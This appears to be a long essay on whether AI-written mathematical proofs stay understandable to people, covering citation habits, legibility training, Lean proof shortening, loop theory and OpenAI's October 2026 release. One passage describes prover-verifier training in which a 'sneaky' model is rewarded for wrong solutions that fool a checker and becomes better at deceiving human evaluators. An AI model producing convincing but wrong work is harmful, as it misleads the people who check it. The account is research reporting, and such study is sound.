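Where people cite an established theorem, the models tend to go back to the definitions, a habit that Li and colleagues call "building from the ground up". When a proof by Opus took a different route from Heath's, nearly half of its extra references were to results that Heath's own references depend on. So the models often used the same chain of reasoning but started from more basic results. They departed from Heath's route more often when his proof was long. Opus did so for 10% of his shortest proofs and 69% of his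 longest.

Li and colleagues instructed GPT-6 Astra to prefer propositions that Euclid had already proved, but this had a negligible effect. With every version of the prompt, between 42% and 48% of the model's references were still to definitions and axioms.

If AI systems also re-prove known theorems in research instead of citing them, that would help explain why their proofs are long and full of routine detail. Citing a theorem by name lets the reader take in a page of argument as one fact, an advantage that is lost when the proof derives the theorem again each time.

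But references are only a proxy for readability, as Proposition 18 of Book V shows. It states that if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. For example, 2 : 3 = 4 : 6, so 5 : 3 = 10 : 6. The proof in Heath's Euclid is by contradiction and cites three earlier propositions. The AI proof cites none of these and works directly from Euclid's definition of equal ratios. By this definition, a : b = c : d if, for all whole numbers m and n, m × a compares with n × b (larger, equal or smaller) in the same way as m × c compares with n × d.

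A direct argument of this kind can be short. To compare m(a + b) with nb, we can subtract mb from both, which leaves ma and (n − m)b. If n is greater than m, then by the definition c and d give the same result as a and b. Otherwise, m(a + b) is always larger than nb, and m(c + d) is always larger than nd. So the two ratios are equal. Many modern readers would find this easier than Euclid's version because they need only one definition and no earlier propositions, even though its overlap with Heath is zero.

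The table shows the same thing for whole proofs. Fable 5.1 followed Heath's route most closely but wrote more than twice as many words as he did. GPT-6 Astra departed furthest from it but was the most concise of the three models. Nobody in the study asked readers which proofs they understood best.

Two features of the design probably exaggerate the difference. The models had to list everything they used, whereas Heath often leaves obvious definitions and axioms unstated, which explains some of the gap between 13% and 40%. It doesn't explain all of it, because the models still cited more distant results than Heath when Li and colleagues counted only references to propositions. Also, the 0.68 figure compares a model with itself. A fairer human counterpart would compare proofs by two different people, but Heath's text is the only human version in the study.

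### Training models to write checkable solutions

Asking a model for a more human style barely worked on Euclid, but companies can also train for legibility. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They had found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check. Their remedy was a game between models:

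1. A small model, the verifier, learns from marked examples to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Larger models, the provers, learn two roles. In the helpful role, they earn a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, they earn one for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and the cycle repeats.

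The verifier is small because it stands in for a person who knows less than the prover. As training went on, people working under time limits judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although they took no part in it. They judged the sneaky solutions less accurately, so the method also produced a model that was better at deceiving them. The model trained to be legible solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers.

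Understanding a proof takes much more than checking it. These solutions were a few lines of arithmetic, and the evaluators only had to decide whether they were right. A reader can confirm every line of a longer proof, such as the half-page proof of the Robbins conjecture, without seeing why the lines together prove the result. Lean already checks proofs better than a hurried person can.

Later work has extended the idea to proofs in ordinary language. DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to score such proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and to list their faults, then used the scores to train a model that writes proofs. A sound proof that leaves out details scores only 0.5. This scoring favours completeness, and it may even encourage models to spell out what every reader knows, the habit that annoyed First Proof's referees. The referees' verdict in October 2026 suggests that companies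 have not yet found a training method that reliably produces good exposition.

### Shortening formal proofs automatically

Shortening is easier to automate than explaining, because Lean can confirm that a shorter file still proves the theorem. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to shorten Lean proofs without human examples. The model proposes a shorter version, Lean checks it, and successful versions become training material. The model then repeatedly shortens its own output. It cut the length of AI-written proofs of school contest problems by 87% on average, and of proofs of problems from the Putnam competition for university students by 57%.

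Long proofs can also be shortened considerably. The formal proof of a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions lost 60% of its lines, but at about 200,000 lines it is still far from something a mathematician would choose to read. The ordinary proof, which five mathematicians published in 2017, takes 17 pages, although it relies on earlier papers.

Some shortening makes a proof less informative. The five-line Lean proof that m × n is even whenever n is even shows the reader the number m × k, which is the whole idea. Mathlib already contains a theorem to this effect, so one line is enough:

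```lean
example : ∀ m n : ℕ, Even n → Even (m * n) := fun m _ h => h.mul_left m
```

One proof applies a library theorem called `mul_left` to the assumption that n is even. It is correct and very short, but it doesn't explain why the statement is true. Citing an established theorem helps a reader who knows that theorem but hides the argument from one who doesn't, so a proof's line count doesn't show whether a particular reader will understand it.

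Removing unnecessary steps from a proof is different from finding a better argument. Pruning shortened the Riemann proof only a little, and the large reduction came from rewriting the argument. Automatic shortening therefore helps by leaving less to explain, but someone still has to find the idea.

### Teaching people a machine's concepts

Better writing may not be enough if a machine relies on ideas that people don't have. The clearest attempt to teach people such ideas comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of its ideas and teach them to four leading grandmasters.

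Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the moves it chose from the moves it rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions, and if AlphaZero's own games expressed it better than human games did. The second test removed ideas that people probably already had.

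Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. The researchers then showed the grandmaster AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions. Finally, the grandmaster tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first.

This is encouraging, since the concepts came from a machine's internal activity and people seem to have learned at least some of them. But the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle, or from learning to expect strange moves. The grandmasters also learned the concepts from examples, without names or definitions, so they may have acquired a feel for the moves that they could not put into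 words.

A chess player only has to choose a good move and can do so by feel, but a mathematician has to state a concept exactly before using it in a proof. Language models can already put their suggestions into words, however, as Claude did with the chains of theta lifts, so number theorists did not have to extract that idea from Claude's internal activity. They lacked an account of what would lead anyone to think of it. Studying more examples of Claude's work might help them with that, as studying examples helped the grandmasters.

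### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these tests measures whether people understand a theorem because a machine explained it to them. Referees judged the writing and Li and colleagues counted references, while OpenAI's evaluators only spotted wrong answers. A better experiment would start with theorems that AI systems proved first and that hardly anyone has studied. OpenAI's October 2026 release contains plenty. Graduate students in the right field would spend the same number of hours on a theorem, in one of four randomly chosen groups:

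| Group | What the students study |
|---|---|
| Proof only | The machine's original proof |
| AI text | An explanation written by an AI system |
| AI tutor | The same explanation, and a chance to ask the system questions |
| Specialist | An explanation by a mathematician who has worked through the proof |

The first group provides the comparison the chess study lacked. Two weeks later, without notes or AI, each student would try to rebuild the main argument in front of an examiner who does not know which group the student was in. This is Buzzard's standard for understanding. The examiner would also change one assumption in the theorem and ask whether the method still works, to test whether the student knows what each part of the proof is for. Some of the AI explanations should include a false account of the strategy, like the one in the computability proof, to see how many students notice.

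Finding enough students for such an experiment would be hard. If 40% of students could rebuild an argument from the proof alone and 70% could do so after a good explanation, the experiment would need about 42 students in each of four groups, or 168 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few universities have that many students in one specialty, so several would have to take part and pool their results over many theorems. There are not enough specialists to run the experiment on the hardest part of the Riemann proof.

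The most interesting comparison would be between the tutor group and the specialist group. If they did equally well, anyone willing to spend the time could understand obscure theorems as well as famous ones. But students might follow a proof while the tutor answered their questions and be unable to reconstruct it two weeks later. They would then have access to both the proof and its explanation only through a machine.

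## Whether whole branches, and not only single theorems, go out of reach

If nobody can explain one theorem, people can still understand most of the branch around it, because they know the branch's definitions, methods and open questions. A whole branch could become inaccessible to people if such theorems accumulated and new work depended on them. Two areas of algebra have relied on machine proofs for years, and since October 2026 AI systems have been adding results to most fields at once.

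### Loop theory

A quasigroup is a set with a multiplication in which ax = b and ya = b each have exactly one solution, whatever a and b are. A loop is a quasigroup with an identity, an element that leaves everything unchanged. A group is a loop in which people can move brackets freely. This loop has five elements:

| × | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
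| **2** | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **3** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **4** | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| **5** | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The identity is 1. Brackets matter, because (2 × 3) × 3 = 4 × 3 = 5 but 2 × (3 × 3) = 2 × 1 = 2. Every element times itself gives 1. In a group, this would mean that the order of multiplication didn't matter, but here 2 × 3 = 4 and 3 × 2 = 5. People who learned algebra with groups are often tempted to take steps that are invalid in loops. A prover takes only steps that follow from the axioms, and the axioms of loop theory are a few equations, so the subject suits saturation provers well.

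In 1996 Kenneth Kunen used Otter, a theorem prover by William McCune, to show that a quasigroup must be a loop if it obeys any one of the four Moufang identities. The proof is short for one of them, (xy)(zx) = (x(yz))x. For any element a, let f be the solution of fa = a.

1. Put x = a and z = f. The identity becomes (ay)a = (a(yf))a. Cancelling a on both sides leaves y = yf, so f changes nothing when it multiplies from the right.
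2. Put x = f and y = a. The identity becomes az = f(az). Every element has the form az for some z, so f changes nothing from the left either.

J. D. Phillips and David Stanovský surveyed the results that loop theorists had obtained with provers in *Automated Theorem Proving in Quasigroup and Loop Theory* (2010). By then loop theorists mostly used Prover9, McCune's successor to Otter. Phillips and Stanovský also ran several provers on the same problems and found that Prover9 did not necessarily perform best.

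The longest proofs come from a project of Michael Kinyon, Robert Veroff and Petr Vojtěchovský. In a group, an inner mapping sends x to a⁻¹xa for some fixed a. If all the inner mappings commute with one another, the group is nearly commutative, in the sense that treating its central elements (those that commute with everything) as trivial makes it commutative. Loops have further inner mappings, which measure how much the placement of brackets affects a product. The three mathematicians ask whether a loop with commuting inner mappings is similarly close to being a group.

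Veroff first proves an easier version with extra assumptions. He gives the lines of that proof to the prover as hints, so that it favours similar expressions, then removes an assumption and searches again. In *Loops with Abelian Inner Mapping Groups* (2013), he and his colleagues reported that the answer is yes for several families of loops, but that the derivations are very long and often no higher-level human proof exists.

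Specialists in an ordinary branch of algebra have worked with unexplained theorems for more than a decade. The subject is still within their reach, since they choose which families of loops to study and which assumptions to drop, and they know what every equation means. The lack of explanations may be why they have to treat the loops one family at a time, because a proof that doesn't show why a theorem holds gives little hint about the next family.

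### Twenty-two million implications

In September 2024 Terence Tao proposed a project that had no human proof to imitate. It concerned magmas, which are sets with an operation ◇ that need not obey any law. Tao listed the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, and the project was to decide, for each ordered pair, whether the first law implies the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

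For example, commutativity does not imply associativity. Let x ◇ y be the winner of x and y in rock, paper, scissors. The order of x and y does not matter, but (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock.

Volunteers settled the questions together, and Lean checked all the answers. Small tables like this one disproved most of the false implications. There are only about 4.3 billion tables with four elements, so a computer can go through them. Saturation provers such as Vampire proved many of the true implications. Most of the other answers followed by logic from those already found, because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. About 10,700 direct proofs and 587,000 direct refutations were enough to settle everything. About 37% of the implications are true.

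The hard cases were false implications whose only counterexamples are infinite magmas. For many of these, participants used a greedy construction. To build a magma that obeys law A but breaks law B, they start with an almost empty multiplication table whose few entries already break B. They fill one empty cell at a time with a brand-new element, then add whatever entries law A forces. If they can show that this never puts two different values in one cell, they can continue forever, and the finished table obeys A and breaks B. The method depends on finding a rule that prevents such clashes. Participants also adapted methods from group theory to build large magmas from small ones.

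Nobody has read most of the proofs or has a reason to, because the interesting parts are the overall pattern and the new constructions. But people found those constructions because the provers had failed on the hard cases. Language models contributed little in 2024 and 2025, but the systems of late 2026 would leave people fewer hard cases to learn from.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of papers by a model that it had not released. Reports give different totals, mostly because they count different things:

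| Count | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 722 | Papers in the release |
| 719 | Papers left after OpenAI withdrew three |
| 372 | Open problems, each with one or more papers |
| 377 | Results, according to some news reports |
| 300 | Main results that OpenAI counted as formalized in Lean |

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) confirms that OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups. Konstantin Kakaes gives the figure as 377, as does 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI一次性公开377项AI数学成果* (in Chinese), citing unnamed foreign media. Neither explains the extra five, so 372 is the safer number.

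OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs, which usually take more work to understand.

OpenAI has not published the exact share of its results that came from a single prompt. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that the company said "most" came from one prompt to one agent. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said almost all did. Outsiders can't check either version, since only ten results came with their prompts. The one known exception is the most famous result, a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis",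 which did not come from the standard procedure.

According to that result, the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰. Leaving out constants, the result limits the error in the usual estimate of that number to about 10⁸⁷·⁵, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10⁵⁰. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich as saying that a person who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

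Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that, besides withdrawing three papers, OpenAI had revised more than a dozen by 8 October. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level. The Lean code is a weaker safeguard than its quantity suggests, because some of it does not state the main theorem of its paper.

### Who reads the results

Some specialists immediately recognised their own work in the release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he has used for years, which replaces a curved space with an object from the theory of long-run averages. The model used it in its solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He was stunned but could see what the model had done. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of the quasi-Riemann result as "complete science fiction".

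Other readers have had more trouble understanding the papers. Ten days after the release, Jeremy Avigad, Kevin Buzzard and five other experts in formalization wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that the mathematics was astonishing and most of the write-ups "impenetrable". Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 722 papers a specialist has read from start to finish.

In First Proof's June test, 30 specialists refereed 39 solutions to problems that people had solved in eight pages or fewer. At that ratio, refereeing the October papers would take roughly 555 specialists, and these papers can be far longer. The quasi-Riemann paper has 199 pages. One person spending a working week on each of the 372 problems would need about eight years. The model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro for an average result, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in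 mathematics*.

The same specialists have other papers to read. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, about half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI. Johannes Schmitt, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, told the magazine that some people publish long technical manuscripts outside their own area without admitting that a machine wrote them.

For whole branches, it matters most that some of the October results depend on others in the same release. One 62-page paper deals with Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. (This one does, with x = 3 and y = 5.) In October, according to Leech and colleagues, the proof depended on two other new results in the release that nobody had confirmed, and four other papers cited the quasi-Riemann theorem. A specialist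 who wants to understand the paper on Hilbert's problem therefore has at least three machine-written papers to absorb. If later machine papers cite that one, their readers will have even more to absorb.

So far the layers of machine-made results are thin, and people have added to them. Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis began with a result from OpenAI, and six weeks after the release his theorem made the bound of 7/8 obsolete.

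### Using a theorem that nobody can explain

People cite a theorem by its statement, so they can start using it right away even if nobody has explained its proof. Results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, such as Miller's test for primes, no longer need that assumption, and people can use them without reading Alpöge's proof.

In 1997 Jean-Marc Deshouillers, Gove Effinger, Herman te Riele and Dmitrii Zinoviev proved that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes (for example, 35 = 5 + 11 + 19). Their proof assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. In 2013 Harald Helfgott posted a proof without that assumption, but he had to sharpen the known methods of estimating sums over primes. Anyone who accepts Alpöge's theorems can now get the result from the 1997 paper without using Helfgott's proof.

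That saves a great deal of work, but Helfgott developed his estimates because he could not take the shortcut. If Alpöge's theorem had been available in 1997, mathematicians would have had much less reason to work them out. The Fields Medalists had this loss in mind when they wrote about fertile ground. It doesn't depend on whether the tool's proof is readable, because a short and beautiful proof of the hypothesis would have removed the same incentive.

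Users still have to know exactly what a theorem covers. The decimal expansion of 1/7, 0.142857142857…, repeats every six digits, the longest period possible for 7. In 1967 Christopher Hooley showed that 1/p has the longest possible period, p − 1, for infinitely many primes p if a version of the Riemann hypothesis holds for certain larger number systems. Neither Alpöge's five theorems nor the later extensions to totally real and CM fields cover those systems. Lean would catch the mistake of citing "the Riemann hypothesis" to complete Hooley's argument, but a careless reader might not.

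Extending the method to Hooley's number systems would require a person or a machine to modify the proof. When people can cite a theorem but not modify its proof, they can't extend its method to new cases. Geometers have used the Kepler conjecture for years in this way. The number theory method was at first just as closed to changes, but Axiom and Liu modified it within ten days, with a lot of help from AI.

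Mathematicians can also refuse to call the Lean file a proof and still use the theorem, since the Lean code is enough for someone who wants to cite it. Cutts recalls in *AI is turning math into a science* (2026) that Jordan Ellenberg said, a year before Alpöge's announcement, that he would not consider a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis a proof and would not care that it existed. An expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's explanatory note read as if an insane person had written it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

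### Who can use the machines

People may be able to follow a result without having access to the system that found it. The model behind the October release was internal to OpenAI, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude made the August advance on the zeros of the zeta function. Outsiders can't ask those systems about their proofs, although they can ask a public model. For the October results, OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning in ten of 372 cases.

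A week before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. TechSpot reports that OpenAI followed some of the group's recommendations but rejected this one, saying that testing its internal models helps it build better tools for science. The company says it is working to release the model responsibly.

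Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least for ordinary results. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each October result cost between $100 and $1,000. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* gives about $2,000 for the computation behind the successful solutions that OpenAI announced in August. A research grant can cover sums like these, but not the Navier–Stokes project, for which OpenAI ran 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars.

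The advantage of the private models may also be short-lived. Alpöge said that the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of the August results within 24 hours, from a generic prompt and without internet access. This is only modest evidence, because he works for OpenAI's main competitor and nobody has made a controlled comparison, but it suggests that public models lag private ones by months.

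In a joint statement on 5 December 2026 about recent advances in cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had told the US government about weaknesses that they say pose no immediate threat to the public. According to The New York Times, the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

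This is the clearest case so far of mathematics that most mathematicians can't reach, and the reason is secrecy, not difficulty. Cryptographers who could probably follow the arguments are not allowed to see them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, says nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, secrecy will delay access by some months or years but will not close the subject.

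### What mathematicians propose

The *Leiden Declaration* of June 2026 asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and insists that credit and responsibility belong to people. It had more than 2,300 signatories that summer, according to The Washington Post.

The declaration's authorship clause matters to whether branches stay within reach, because an author is someone others can ask. David Holmes, who helped to write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that the author has always been the person who had the idea, wrote the text, would be embarrassed by a mistake, and could answer questions about the work. Companies now assign authorship in different ways. OpenAI signs such papers with the company's name, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. A reader with a question about a step in an October paper has no named person to write to.

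Hexagon, a new server for mathematics preprints, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of the text an AI system wrote and how much of it they understand. Contributors may overstate their understanding, but if they answer honestly, Hexagon could become the best record of which results no person understands.

Other proposals concern formal libraries. After the successes of 2026, some AI enthusiasts called for formalizing all of mathematics as fast as possible. Avigad and colleagues sympathize with the aim but think doing it badly would be worse than not doing it at all, because a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. When the company Math Inc. produced AI-written code about sphere packing, a team of mathematicians was already formalizing the eight-dimensional case. They found that the company's code wasn't worth the trouble of cleaning up,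 so they discarded it and continued their own work, still with plenty of help from AI.

Avigad and colleagues want one comprehensive, high-quality library, far larger than any that exists. AI systems would write formal proofs as they worked and check them in Lean, and people would use the library to look for generalizations and for links between fields. Avigad and colleagues say the labs handled two AI results well, the unit-distance counterexample and the August theorem about zeros, because other mathematicians built on both.

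Their claim that a bad formalization does lasting damage is a prediction. They have good evidence that people don't reuse hastily written code, but machines do reuse it. Axiom's agents, for example, built on Tau Ceti despite its unchecked definitions. If this continues, agents will keep using such libraries, and a person who wants to join in will have to learn definitions that nobody wrote with people in mind.

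### What a machine-only branch would look like

A branch would count as machine-only if its new results rested mainly on theorems or definitions that no person could explain, and if people could no longer judge which questions were worth asking. Both conditions would have to hold for some years despite serious efforts by specialists, since almost any new proof would meet the first one initially.

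| Field | Definitions | Methods | Choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop theory | People's | Shared, with no explanation for some of the longest proofs | People's |
| Implications between short laws | People's | Mostly machines', with people's constructions for hard cases | People's |
| Finite simple groups in Lean | Partly machines', and hardly checked | People's, from the published proof | People's |
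| Number theory around the Riemann proof | People's | Shared, with the main idea known and the hard estimates still to digest | People's, with suggestions from Claude |

No field meets the standard. People chose the questions in all four cases, and probably in the October release too, where the model worked on open problems it was given. The Lean version of the classification comes closest on definitions, but group theorists can compare its definitions with the ones in their books. Cryptography also fails, because what keeps people out is a lack of permission.

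For a branch of mathematics to become accessible only through machines, AI systems would have to propose its definitions and conjectures, as Jacob Tsimerman expects them to, and then prove theorems about those definitions in libraries that only agents use. The October release had at most two or three layers of machine results, all about objects that people had defined.

Small fields are at greater risk of going out of human reach than famous ones. Hundreds of people would want to understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but loop theory depends on a small community, and its longest proofs have gone unexplained for years. If its specialists retired without students, automated provers could go on deriving new theorems about loops indefinitely. Nobody would have the training to follow the proofs, even if they were all within human ability.
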